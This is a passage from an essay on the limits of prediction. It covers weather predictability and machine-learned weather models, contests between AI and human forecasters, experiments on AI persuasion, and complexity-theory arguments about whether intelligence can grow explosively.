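Weather is the best test case because forecasters can check their predictions every day. The traditional limit on forecasts is about two weeks. People usually credit it to Lorenz, but *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. Errors in the report's early computer model doubled every five days, so they grew only sevenfold in two weeks. The estimate therefore depended heavily on the size of the initial errors.

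Lorenz distinguished whether forecasts have a limit from how far ahead that limit is. Lorenz (1975) noted that the theory guaranteeing the decay of predictability "says nothing about the rate of decay". Lorenz (1982) added that the atmosphere's failure to repeat itself proves that it is unstable, but doesn't show how far ahead forecasts must fail. That range has to be estimated from simulations.

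Vonich and Hakim summarise several later estimates. One study found that cutting today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Others ran a detailed simulation twice from nearly identical starting states, and the two runs became unrelated after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts, which cancels some of the random error, extended the limit to about 23 days. The estimates differ partly because the researchers defined a useful forecast differently.

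Forecasts have not reached any of these limits. The common test counts a forecast as useful while its departures from the seasonal average have a correlation of at least 0.6 with those of the actual weather. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that their own machine-learned model passed this test for 9.1 days when forecasting air pressure patterns about 5 km up. Pangu-Weather, a well-known earlier model, passed it for 9.3 days.

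Models of this kind learn from about 40 years of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that these models beat the best physics-based models on many common measures, and that leading forecasting centres are putting them into operation. *AICON* (2026) describes one such operational model. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones.

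Their success also overturned an earlier supposed ceiling. Researchers had long doubted that anyone could forecast weather from past data alone, and one estimate was that it would take 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate applied only to the method of finding a past day almost identical to today and copying what happened next, though people had taken it as a limit on any forecasting from past data. Neural networks instead learn general patterns, and can apply what they learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm in another.

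### Hindcasts that last a month

Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a machine-learned weather model built by Google DeepMind, to challenge the two-week limit. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the actual weather, and adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, repeating the process many times. Ten days into the forecast, the adjusted runs had 86 percent less squared error than the originals, and even the worst case improved by 77 percent. In a subset of 61 runs, adjusted to fit up to 32 days of weather, the correlation with the actual weather stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days.

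These runs are hindcasts, since the method uses weather that a real forecaster would not yet know. In a chaotic system, knowing what happened later makes it possible to work out the starting state very precisely. For example, someone who films a pinball through 12 bounces can work out its starting position with atomic precision, because the error shrinks fivefold with each bounce traced back, but this wouldn't help them predict the next game.

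The precision involved also suggests that no instrument could supply such starting states, since no weather station measures temperature to even seven significant digits. Vonich and Hakim first used ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about seven digits, and the gains stopped at around 14 days because longer runs needed finer adjustments. To go further, they had to use numbers with about sixteen digits.

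The method may also be correcting the model's flaws instead of finding the true state of the atmosphere. The starting state contains roughly ten million adjustable numbers, and small changes to them have large effects later, so the method might steer GraphCast along the observed path even if the real atmosphere followed that path for reasons the model leaves out. Vonich and Hakim reply that the adjustable numbers amount to only 1.6 percent of the numbers in the 32-day path that GraphCast has to match. The average adjustment also makes physical sense, because it strengthens tropical air circulation, which weather-balloon data suggest the original records underestimate. But applying only this average adjustment cuts the error by just 1 to 2 percent, so nearly all of the gain comes from changes specific to each date.

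The best check was to feed the adjusted starting states to a different model, Pangu-Weather. In an earlier study of a single heatwave, adjusted states had helped Pangu-Weather about as much as GraphCast. Across all 732 dates, they reduced Pangu-Weather's error at four days by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. Some of the correction was real, but much of it was specific to GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which also explains some of the difference.

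### Whether these models can test the limit

Selz and Craig (2023) had already found a reason to distrust machine-learned models on this question. When they changed Pangu-Weather's starting state very slightly, the difference grew only slowly, with no sign of the fast small-scale growth that Lorenz described and meteorologists call the butterfly effect. Their 2026 follow-up, *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six machine-learned models against ICON, a physics-based one, using differences a thousand times smaller than the usual uncertainty about the starting state.

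In the most detailed version of ICON, the energy of the error grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining. None of the machine-learned models reproduced this. Some showed no fast growth, and in others the fast growth came from numerical noise. In two of those, the growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the models on a different type of processor.

They then varied the initial error from its usual size to a thousandth of that. In ICON, reducing the error steadily lengthened the forecast horizon until the error was about a tenth of today's. After that the gains shrank, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. In the machine-learned models without noise, the horizon kept growing, as in the simple formula with constant λ.

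Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast well but did not reproduce the effect. Training on the full data gave networks that reproduced something like it, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed the same trade-off when run in one-hour steps instead of one-day steps. Its errors grew more realistically, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

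This weakens the case for a 30-day limit, because GraphCast may have learned an atmosphere in which small errors grow more slowly than in the real one. Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small-scale errors may barely affect large weather systems in reality, in which case the machine-learned models are right to leave out the fast growth. Selz and Craig consider the physics-based models more reliable here, but those models also only approximate the atmosphere, and Selz and Craig tested a single starting date. Chen and colleagues used the same date to test newer models that produce a range of forecasts. They also found fast small-scale growth missing, most clearly in NeuralGCM-ENS. At the 400 km scale, the other three models started with as much spread as they could have, so their spread had no room to grow.

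The two sides agree about today's forecasts. Durran and Gingrich (2014), who studied simulations of two winter storms, concluded that errors in the large-scale weather may often limit forecasts more than errors rising from the smallest scales. Selz and Craig likewise expect the butterfly effect to dominate only once initial errors fall to about a tenth of their present size. Better observations should therefore still extend forecasts by several days. The two sides disagree about what happens beyond that, and the hindcasts can't settle it. They don't show that anyone with only today's observations could forecast further ahead. A stronger test would be to find the improved starting states before the weather happens, or to check whether they also work in a physics-based model.

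### Predicting the statistics instead

The statistics of a chaotic system may be easy to predict even when nobody can predict its path. In the number sequence above, the long-run average is 0.5 for almost every starting number, and about a fifth of the values fall below 0.1. Similarly, nobody can say today whether it will rain in London on 1 July 2040, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January that year.

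The statistics are enough for many purposes. An engineer designing a sea wall, for example, only needs to know how often high waves will come. But a ship's captain deciding whether to sail on a particular day three weeks from now needs to know whether the waves will be high that day, and she can't learn that from the statistics.

The statistics can also be unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson describe chaotic systems that settle into different patterns depending on how they start, and others whose patterns change unpredictably over time. Suppose an ocean current averages 20°C in one state and 10°C in another, and chaotic disturbances determine when it switches. Hardly any year would then be close to the long-run average of 15°C, and a century of records from the warm state would not help predict when the cold one will begin.

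Outside changes cause a similar problem. Lorenz's simple equations for a heated fluid move between chaotic, regular and mixed behaviour as one parameter rises, according to lecture notes from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. Statistics gathered at one value of the parameter can therefore be misleading at another. Hassanzadeh and colleagues raise this worry about machine-learned climate models. These models can closely reproduce the statistics of the simulations they learned from, but simplified models with missing variables have failed to predict how a system responds when something pushes it from outside, as greenhouse gases do to the climate.

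### One chaotic part does not make everything unpredictable

Whether chaos matters to a forecast depends on how long errors take to double compared with the period of the forecast. People often overlook this and conclude that nothing about a system can be predicted because some part of it is chaotic. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, but errors in predicting them take about five million years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7). Over a thousand years they grow by about 0.02 percent, so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

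Different parts of one system can also have very different horizons. In simulations that Selz and Craig describe, tiny errors scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours, while the largest weather systems stay predictable for about two weeks. Someone who studied only clouds would badly underestimate how far ahead anyone could forecast a cold spell.

Chaos in individual neurons likewise isn't enough to tell us whether a simplified model could simulate a brain. Heninger and Johnson argue that if a single neuron behaves chaotically, especially in one of the less regular ways, no simplified model of it will be good enough, so simulating a brain will require modeling proteins or even atoms. That may be true of some neurons. But the weather models forecast large-scale patterns better when their training data left out the fast small-scale processes, because they learned the average effect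 of those processes without their errors. A brain model might or might not be able to leave out small-scale processes in the same way.

People can also keep a system in states where they can predict it. Heninger points out that professional pinball players rarely let the ball bounce among the disks. They catch it on a flipper, hold it still, and aim for a ramp that scores well and returns the ball to the flippers. Their scores can therefore keep improving even though nobody can predict the thirteenth bounce.

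## Forecasting and persuasion: a predicted ceiling and its tests

No equations govern an election, so nobody can calculate its prediction horizon as they can for a pinball. To test the claim that people are near the ceiling on such a task, researchers have to look for something that beats them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a testable version of this claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

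Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people lose to machines at chess because people are slow and the game rewards long calculations done quickly. They think few real-world tasks are like this ("most tasks aren't like chess", in the words of Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*). Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and stay in charge of the rest. In many other areas, they expect a high irreducible error because events are partly random, and they think people already perform close to that limit.

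This argument combines two claims, and one can be true without the other. The first is that the p(1 − p) term in the Brier score formula, p(1 − p) + (q − p)², is large for events like elections. The second is that the (q − p)² term is small for trained people. Showing that elections are hard to predict supports only the first claim.

The prediction applies only to trained people, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". Narayanan and Kapoor admit they have not settled how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience or poor calibration (events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time). They also give no number for "meaningfully".

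### AI against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a contest that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and software generates the other half from regularly updated data, such as share prices.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to combine them. The difference between its accuracy and the superforecasters' had a p-value of 0.41, so a gap of that size would often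 arise by chance between equally accurate forecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often concern one-off events.

This comparison rests on little human data. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reanalysed the public data and found that 39 superforecasters had made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024. Of the questions they answered, 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions have resolved. The AI systems answered different questions, so on market questions the institute subtracts the market price's Brier score from each forecaster's. The superforecasters beat the price by 0.017 (95 percent interval 0.002 to 0.035), and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022 (interval 0.006 to 0.040). The difference of about 0.005 is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

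Both sides could also see a market price before they answered, and it helped the AI systems a lot. ForecastBench reports accuracy on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50 percent earns 50. According to Dominus, the institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have earned 70.9, compared with 76.6 for Cassi's system and 75.6 for the superforecasters. Most of the accuracy therefore came from a price that human traders had helped to set. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

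Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the contest compares steadily improving machines with human performance measured in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Another objection to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* is that its human score is the median of a crowd's forecasts. That median usually beats any one member, so a single AI system that ties with it has probably overtaken most individual superforecasters.

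### AI against professional teams

Metaculus, a forecasting website, comes closer to the conditions in the prediction because it compares teams on identical questions at the same time. In spring 2026, it had ten professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answer 99 questions that AI bots were also answering. It then combined the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the ten best bots.

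Metaculus scores forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If the Pros gave 70 percent to the outcome of a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 for the bot team means it gave that outcome about 57 percent, and a score of −1.25 means it gave about 69 percent. In the four earlier seasons, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25, with a 95 percent interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

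The summer season was closer still. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 with a p-value of 0.935. These imply a confidence interval of roughly six points on either side, which is too wide to detect a modest lead for either team. The Pros still did better as individuals, taking nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four.

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots enter separately and compete in one ranking. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won it for the first time in September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. But winning against so many entrants takes some luck, and no human team took part. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a writer who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen,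 says such results are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests.

The forecasting prediction, as worded, has held so far. The best AI systems have matched teams of trained people but not meaningfully outperformed them. We would expect a tie if both had reached the ceiling, but also if improving machines were just now passing people, so the tie alone is weak evidence of where the ceiling is. The questions also cover more than geopolitics. One asked how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and a contest limited to elections and wars could come out differently.

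### Persuading strangers by text

The evidence on persuasion is more one-sided. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat, which typically lasted 14 minutes. They chatted with a person or an AI and weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and a persuader's effect is the extra shift in ratings compared with that group.

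| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

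Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win a £1,000 prize. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations.

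The last row compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment. By the same method, the AI's lead before coaching was 6.0 points. Coaching may therefore have closed about a third of the gap, although the debaters' improvement could have been due to chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each person in the first two experiments. The largest was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's.

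The AI's lead came mostly from how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since counting only the accurate claims predicted the effect less well.

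Narayanan and Kapoor argued that speed is irrelevant to most tasks, but in a 14-minute chat it seems to account for nearly all of the AI's advantage. This undermines their reason for the prediction more than the prediction as they worded it. They could reply that simple tools might give people the same speed. A debater with a library of prepared answers could send 300 words in a few seconds, but the experiments prevented this by disabling copy and paste and stopping people from typing while they waited for a reply. Testing the AI against debaters with such tools would be a fairer test of the prediction, but nobody has done so yet.

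### Whether a donation counts

In the fourth experiment, unlike the attitude experiments, being persuaded could cost participants a little money. Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, with 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised about 7p more per person and the AI about 21p more. The AI's lead over the canvassers was 14.7p, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p.

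The prediction is about getting people to do things they have good reason to refuse, such as handing over a password or helping with something dangerous. If giving away money counts as acting against one's self-interest, the prediction has failed, but Narayanan and Kapoor had ruled out this reading in advance. They objected to an earlier study, in which AI persuaded people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily. Someone who gives £1 to Save the Children may be doing what she would want to do on reflection.

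A closer test would have the persuader argue for a choice that leaves the participant worse off and helps nobody she cares about. For example, she might own a £10 voucher and hear arguments for swapping it for a £5 one, after showing that she understands what each is worth. Researchers could repay the loss afterwards. If AI got many more people to swap than trained salespeople did, the prediction would be hard to defend even as worded.

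The self-interest condition also makes the prediction narrower than the argument behind it. The essay names persuasion as an area where human performance is essentially near the limit, but on political attitudes the best people were at least four points below what was possible in the same conversation. The essay gives no separate reason why people should be nearer the limit when the request is harmful. It is plausible that people resist harmful requests more strongly, so that every persuader fails and the ceiling itself is low. Persuasion would then be like the coin toss, with little headroom because nobody can do well. But this is a claim about how firmly people resist, and measuring that would take an experiment like the one with vouchers.

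The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Someone trying to change an election would therefore need to talk to voters shortly before the vote or repeatedly, which favours AI because its conversations are cheap. The participants were paid to keep chatting with a stranger, and AI's lead over human persuaders may not hold against friends or doctors, whom people already trust.

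### Critics and defenders of the prediction

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". "Soon-to-be" may turn out right for forecasting, but it also means that some of the evidence had not yet arrived. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, goes further and states that AI forecasters now equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions. The team results are consistent with AI equaling top humans, and the claim that it beats them rests on contests like the Metaculus Cup.

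According to the same post, people still seem to forecast better than AI on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if a particular party won the next election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there told the blog that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, though gradually improving. These questions matter to governments, which want to know what a policy would change.

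Telling the Future questions whether human forecasters were ever near the limit. Its author grants that AI lacks the feel for how things usually go that people get from experience. But he now thinks such judgement matters less than he once believed, because human forecasters often rely on it only where proper analysis would be too difficult or take too long. He writes that in half an hour a language model can do research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If so, part of a lone forecaster's error comes from a lack of time rather than a lack of data.

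This is also why the mention of teams is the strongest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. Ten people can share a week's reading and average out their individual mistakes, so they recover much of what a fast machine gains over one person. The Metaculus results fit this, since the bots have matched the Pros' combined forecast but have not beaten it. But top forecasters already use AI for research, so it is hard to find a human team that uses only simple tools. A team that relies on AI for its reading may match the machines indefinitely without showing that unaided people are near the ceiling.

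### Estimating how much room is left

When a machine beats the best people at a task, its win proves that they were below the ceiling, but not how far below. Several methods can estimate how much room remains.

Disagreement gives a lower limit on the room. For any two forecasts of a yes-or-no event, the Brier score of their average obeys an exact rule:

score of the average = average of the two scores − ¼ × (difference between the forecasts)²

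Suppose people and machines tie over many questions, but their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points. Averaging the forecasts then improves on either side's score by ¼ × 0.2² = 0.01. Anyone with the same information could do this, so both sides must be at least 0.01 short of the ceiling. In spring 2026 the two Metaculus teams nearly tied. The Pros did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the bots won by larger margins when they won. The teams evidently disagreed quite often, so a mixed team might have beaten both.

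Combining many forecasters of one kind shows how much of their error is individual. If their individual errors are independent, the team's error score is roughly a fixed part plus a part that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the team. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.120 and a team of ten scores 0.102. The shrinking part is then 0.018 × 10/9 = 0.020 for a single forecaster, so no team of similar forecasters, however large, would score below 0.100. That 0.100 includes any mistakes they all share, so the limit for forecasters in general may be lower.

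The gain from combining bots runs out very quickly. Metaculus found that the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. Most of the remaining error must be either irreducible or shared by the best bots. Testing a new kind of bot, with different data or methods, would help to show which.

If progress stops across model generations, that can reveal a ceiling. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the best model's Brier score on ForecastBench fell from 0.117 to 0.102 in a year, leaving it 0.017 behind the superforecasters. The institute extended the trend and expected parity in November 2026, with an interval from January 2026 to November 2027. The July 2026 announcement of parity fell within that interval. At 0.015 a year, the score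 would reach zero, or perfect foresight, in about seven years, so improvement has to slow down before then. It will be useful to see whether it slows near the human score or well below it.

Superforecasters didn't expect AI's progress in forecasting to slow at their level. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028. Tracking this trend also requires a stable scale. Dominus points out that the superforecasters' published score fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts had not changed, because the scale depends on how hard the current pool of questions is.

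Forecasters can also be compared by how far ahead they reach the same accuracy. A 2015 study, which the Hindustan Times describes, found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. The information available at 300 days was therefore enough for that accuracy. It was still available closer to the event, so regular forecasters must have been below the ceiling between 300 and 60 days. Similarly, if bots at 100 days matched Pros at 30, the Pros would have room to improve. If all forecasters, however different their methods, did no better than the historical average more than a certain number of days ahead, that would suggest a data limit, much as long-range weather forecasts become no better than the seasonal average.

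Bots make this easier to study, because a developer can wipe a bot's memory and ask it the same question as of many different dates. But a bot answering questions about the past may come across the outcome. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of published analyses, describes a system that scored 0.108 on questions that had already resolved, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65 percent of its search results. Even a little leakage could matter when the lead is only 0.003.

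AI persuasion has worked so far by making many claims, and the reader's attention probably limits that strategy. Cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. If the effect grows with the logarithm of the number of claims, as the pattern in Hackenburg and colleagues suggests, each doubling adds about 2.6 points. Doubling the AI's usual output would require sending about 3,500 words in 14 minutes, or 250 a minute. That is about as fast as most adults read, and it would leave them no time to reply. A more persuasive system would therefore have to choose its claims better, and these experiments give no estimate of how much that could add.

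## Checking whether computation sets the limit

A host choosing among 50 possible guests has a list of conditions, such as "invite Ann or Ben, or leave out Carl". Nothing is random and no data are missing, so the conditions determine whether any guest list satisfies them all. But there are 2⁵⁰ possible lists, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, and a computer that checks a billion a second would need 13 days to check them all.

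Each additional guest doubles the work. With 70 guests, the same computer would need about 37,000 years, and a computer a million times as fast would need 13 days. A million times more computing power adds only about 20 guests, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If the work grew with the square of the number of guests instead, the same increase would allow 1,000 times as many guests, because 1,000² is a million.

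The table shows the largest problem size n that a computer can handle with two budgets, one a million times the other.

| Steps needed for size n | Largest n with 10¹⁵ steps | Largest n with 10²¹ steps |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 32 million | 32 billion |
| n³ | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 1.05ⁿ | 708 | 991 |
| 2ⁿ | 50 | 70 |

Costs like n² and n³ are *polynomial*, meaning that they grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Costs like 2ⁿ are *exponential*. Exponential costs can grow at very different rates. At 1.05ⁿ, the larger budget adds 283 to the size, compared with 20 at 2ⁿ.

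### What the complexity classes mean

Some problems have no general method, however much time is available. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a tester existed, someone could write a program that runs the tester on its own code and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts, so the prediction would be wrong. Computer scientists call problems like this *undecidable*.

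Whether a mathematical statement follows from the usual axioms is also undecidable, meaning that no single method can settle the question for every statement. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, argue partly from this that open questions in mathematics will stay difficult for computers for essentially the same reason they are difficult for people. However, undecidability doesn't show that any particular statement is hard, and mathematicians work on particular statements. Dean and Naibo add that AI methods had succeeded through brute-force search on statements of simple logical form, but their examples go no further than early 2024.

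Undecidability seldom matters outside mathematics. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that almost all the problems people want to solve are computable, and that the question is which ones are feasible.

Computer scientists study feasibility by sorting problems into classes. *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. *NP* contains those for which someone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The guest-list problem is in NP because a host can check a proposed list against the conditions one by one. Scientific American's *Searching for Easy Answers to Hard Computational Questions* likens the difference to solving a jigsaw puzzle versus recognising that it is complete.

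A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial method for it would give a polynomial method for every problem in NP. According to Communications of the ACM, Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that the guest-list problem, known as *satisfiability* or SAT, is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that P differs from NP, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no polynomial method exists for any NP-hard problem.

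If the conjecture is true, nobody, including a superintelligence, has a method that is certain to solve every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. But as the LessWrong post *10 quick takes about AGI* points out, someone could still solve a particular instance by exploiting a regularity in it, accept an approximate answer, or avoid the problem altogether.

### The argument that complexity keeps AI weak

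In two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam used complexity to argue against an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems design ever better AI systems at a growing pace. Hertling (2014) replied to both posts that February in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*.

Naam's main example is chemistry. Computing power per dollar has grown trillions-fold since the 1950s, but exact calculations are still infeasible for systems with more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods take about N² steps for a system of size N. By analogy, he supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence.

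In the original post, which Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Naam concluded that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70 percent as intelligent as itself. In his calculation, twice the brainpower produces a design √2 ≈ 1.41 times as intelligent as the team, which is about 70 percent of the first AI's level of 2.

This calculation assumes that a team at level 1 can only design a mind at level 1, even though the team has just built one at level 2. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, adds that the AI could always do better than 70 percent by copying itself.

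On his own website, Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, has since replaced the figure. The new AI is now 40 percent more intelligent than its designer, the next one gains 19 percent, and the total gain levels off at a doubling. His numbers fit this rule:

next level = 2 × √(current level)

Starting from 2, the levels are 2.83, 3.36 and 3.67, and they approach 4 without reaching it.

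The limit of 4 depends on every generation having the same time and hardware. If each generation had twice as many machines, and the work divided perfectly among them, the rule would become 2 × √(2 × current level) and the limit would be 8. Naam acknowledges in his second post that the model leaves out new hardware. The larger weakness is that nobody has shown that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, or even established a unit for measuring intelligence.

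Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us about the Future* that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people who can extend what computers can solve "need never fear for lack of work". NASA, for example, now employs far more programmers and mathematicians than it once employed people to do arithmetic by hand. Hard problems do mean there will be work to do, but they give no reason to expect people to stay better than machines at finding new methods.

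A more careful version of the argument appeared in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Computers and algorithms had both improved exponentially for more than 30 years, but the ratings of chess programs had risen roughly linearly. If designing machines is similar, intelligence might improve at a rate proportional only to the logarithm of its current level. A machine that rose from level 2 to level 1 million would then improve just 20 times as fast as before, and its intelligence at time T would grow roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

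According to the post, nobody knows whether machine design is like chess, though its author, who has studied complexity theory, finds it very plausible. Whether returns diminish also depends on the scale used to measure them. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent has expected odds of about 10 to 1, and one rated 800 points above has odds of about 100 to 1, so a linear increase in rating is an exponential increase in odds.

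Gwern fills in the gaps in these arguments and sets them out as a chain of premises:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are in difficult complexity classes.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than other agents can.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly larger reward.
5. Slightly larger rewards have only small long-term consequences.

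The argument concludes that no AI, or group of AIs of any size, could have much effect. Gwern accepts that this follows from the premises but considers every premise questionable or false. The premises about rewards and consequences concern how much an advantage is worth, while the others concern how hard the tasks are.

### Whether real tasks are the hard ones

A proof that a problem is NP-hard establishes *worst-case hardness*, which concerns the hardest instances and may reveal little about typical ones. SAT is NP-hard, for example, yet engineers routinely solve large instances of it. Gwern cites a planning program from 2012 that solved an instance with 1.46 million yes-or-no variables and more than 141 million conditions. The number of combinations to check in an exhaustive search would have had about 440,000 digits.

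SAT programs avoid most of this work by following the consequences of each choice. If the conditions include "invite Ann or Ben" and the program leaves Ann out, it must invite Ben, which may settle whether to invite Carl. In practical problems, one choice often settles thousands of others. When the choices lead to a contradiction, the program records which ones caused it and never tries that combination again.

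The *travelling-salesman problem* shows how much easier a task can become when the answer need not be perfect. The problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. It is NP-hard, and 20 cities already allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ different tours. Even so, Gwern reports that researchers have found the shortest tour for 85,900 cities. For 1,904,711 cities around the world, by 2007 they had found a tour at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible one, or 474 metres per 1,000 kilometres.

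Researchers can know this without knowing the shortest tour, because they can calculate a length that no tour can beat. A crude way is to add up each city's distances to its two nearest neighbours and halve the total. No tour can be shorter than this, because every tour links each city to two others, and adding up those links city by city counts each one twice. Better versions of this method give much tighter bounds.

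The world tour weakens Naam's argument that good answers are unreachable for problems in a hard complexity class, but it also gives some support to the idea that intelligence has a ceiling. Nobody, however intelligent, can shorten that tour by more than 0.0474 percent, so people with good software have almost no room left to improve it.

Some problems are hard even to approximate well. Suppose every condition on the guest list names three different people. A host who decides whether to invite each guest by tossing a coin will satisfy seven-eighths of the conditions on average, because only one of the eight ways the three coins can land breaks a given condition. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed share above seven-eighths is NP-hard, even when some guest list satisfies every condition. This too is a worst-case result, and programs often do far better on practical problems.

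Specialised methods can also be much faster than general ones. A program that sorts a million exam papers by comparing them in pairs needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, because it has to distinguish every possible order. If all the marks are whole numbers from 0 to 100, the program can put each paper into one of 101 piles and finish in a single pass. SAT also becomes easy when every condition names at most two guests. Leaving one of them out then either settles whether the other is invited or has no effect, so the program can follow the consequences without searching through combinations.

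### Hardware, and who is ahead

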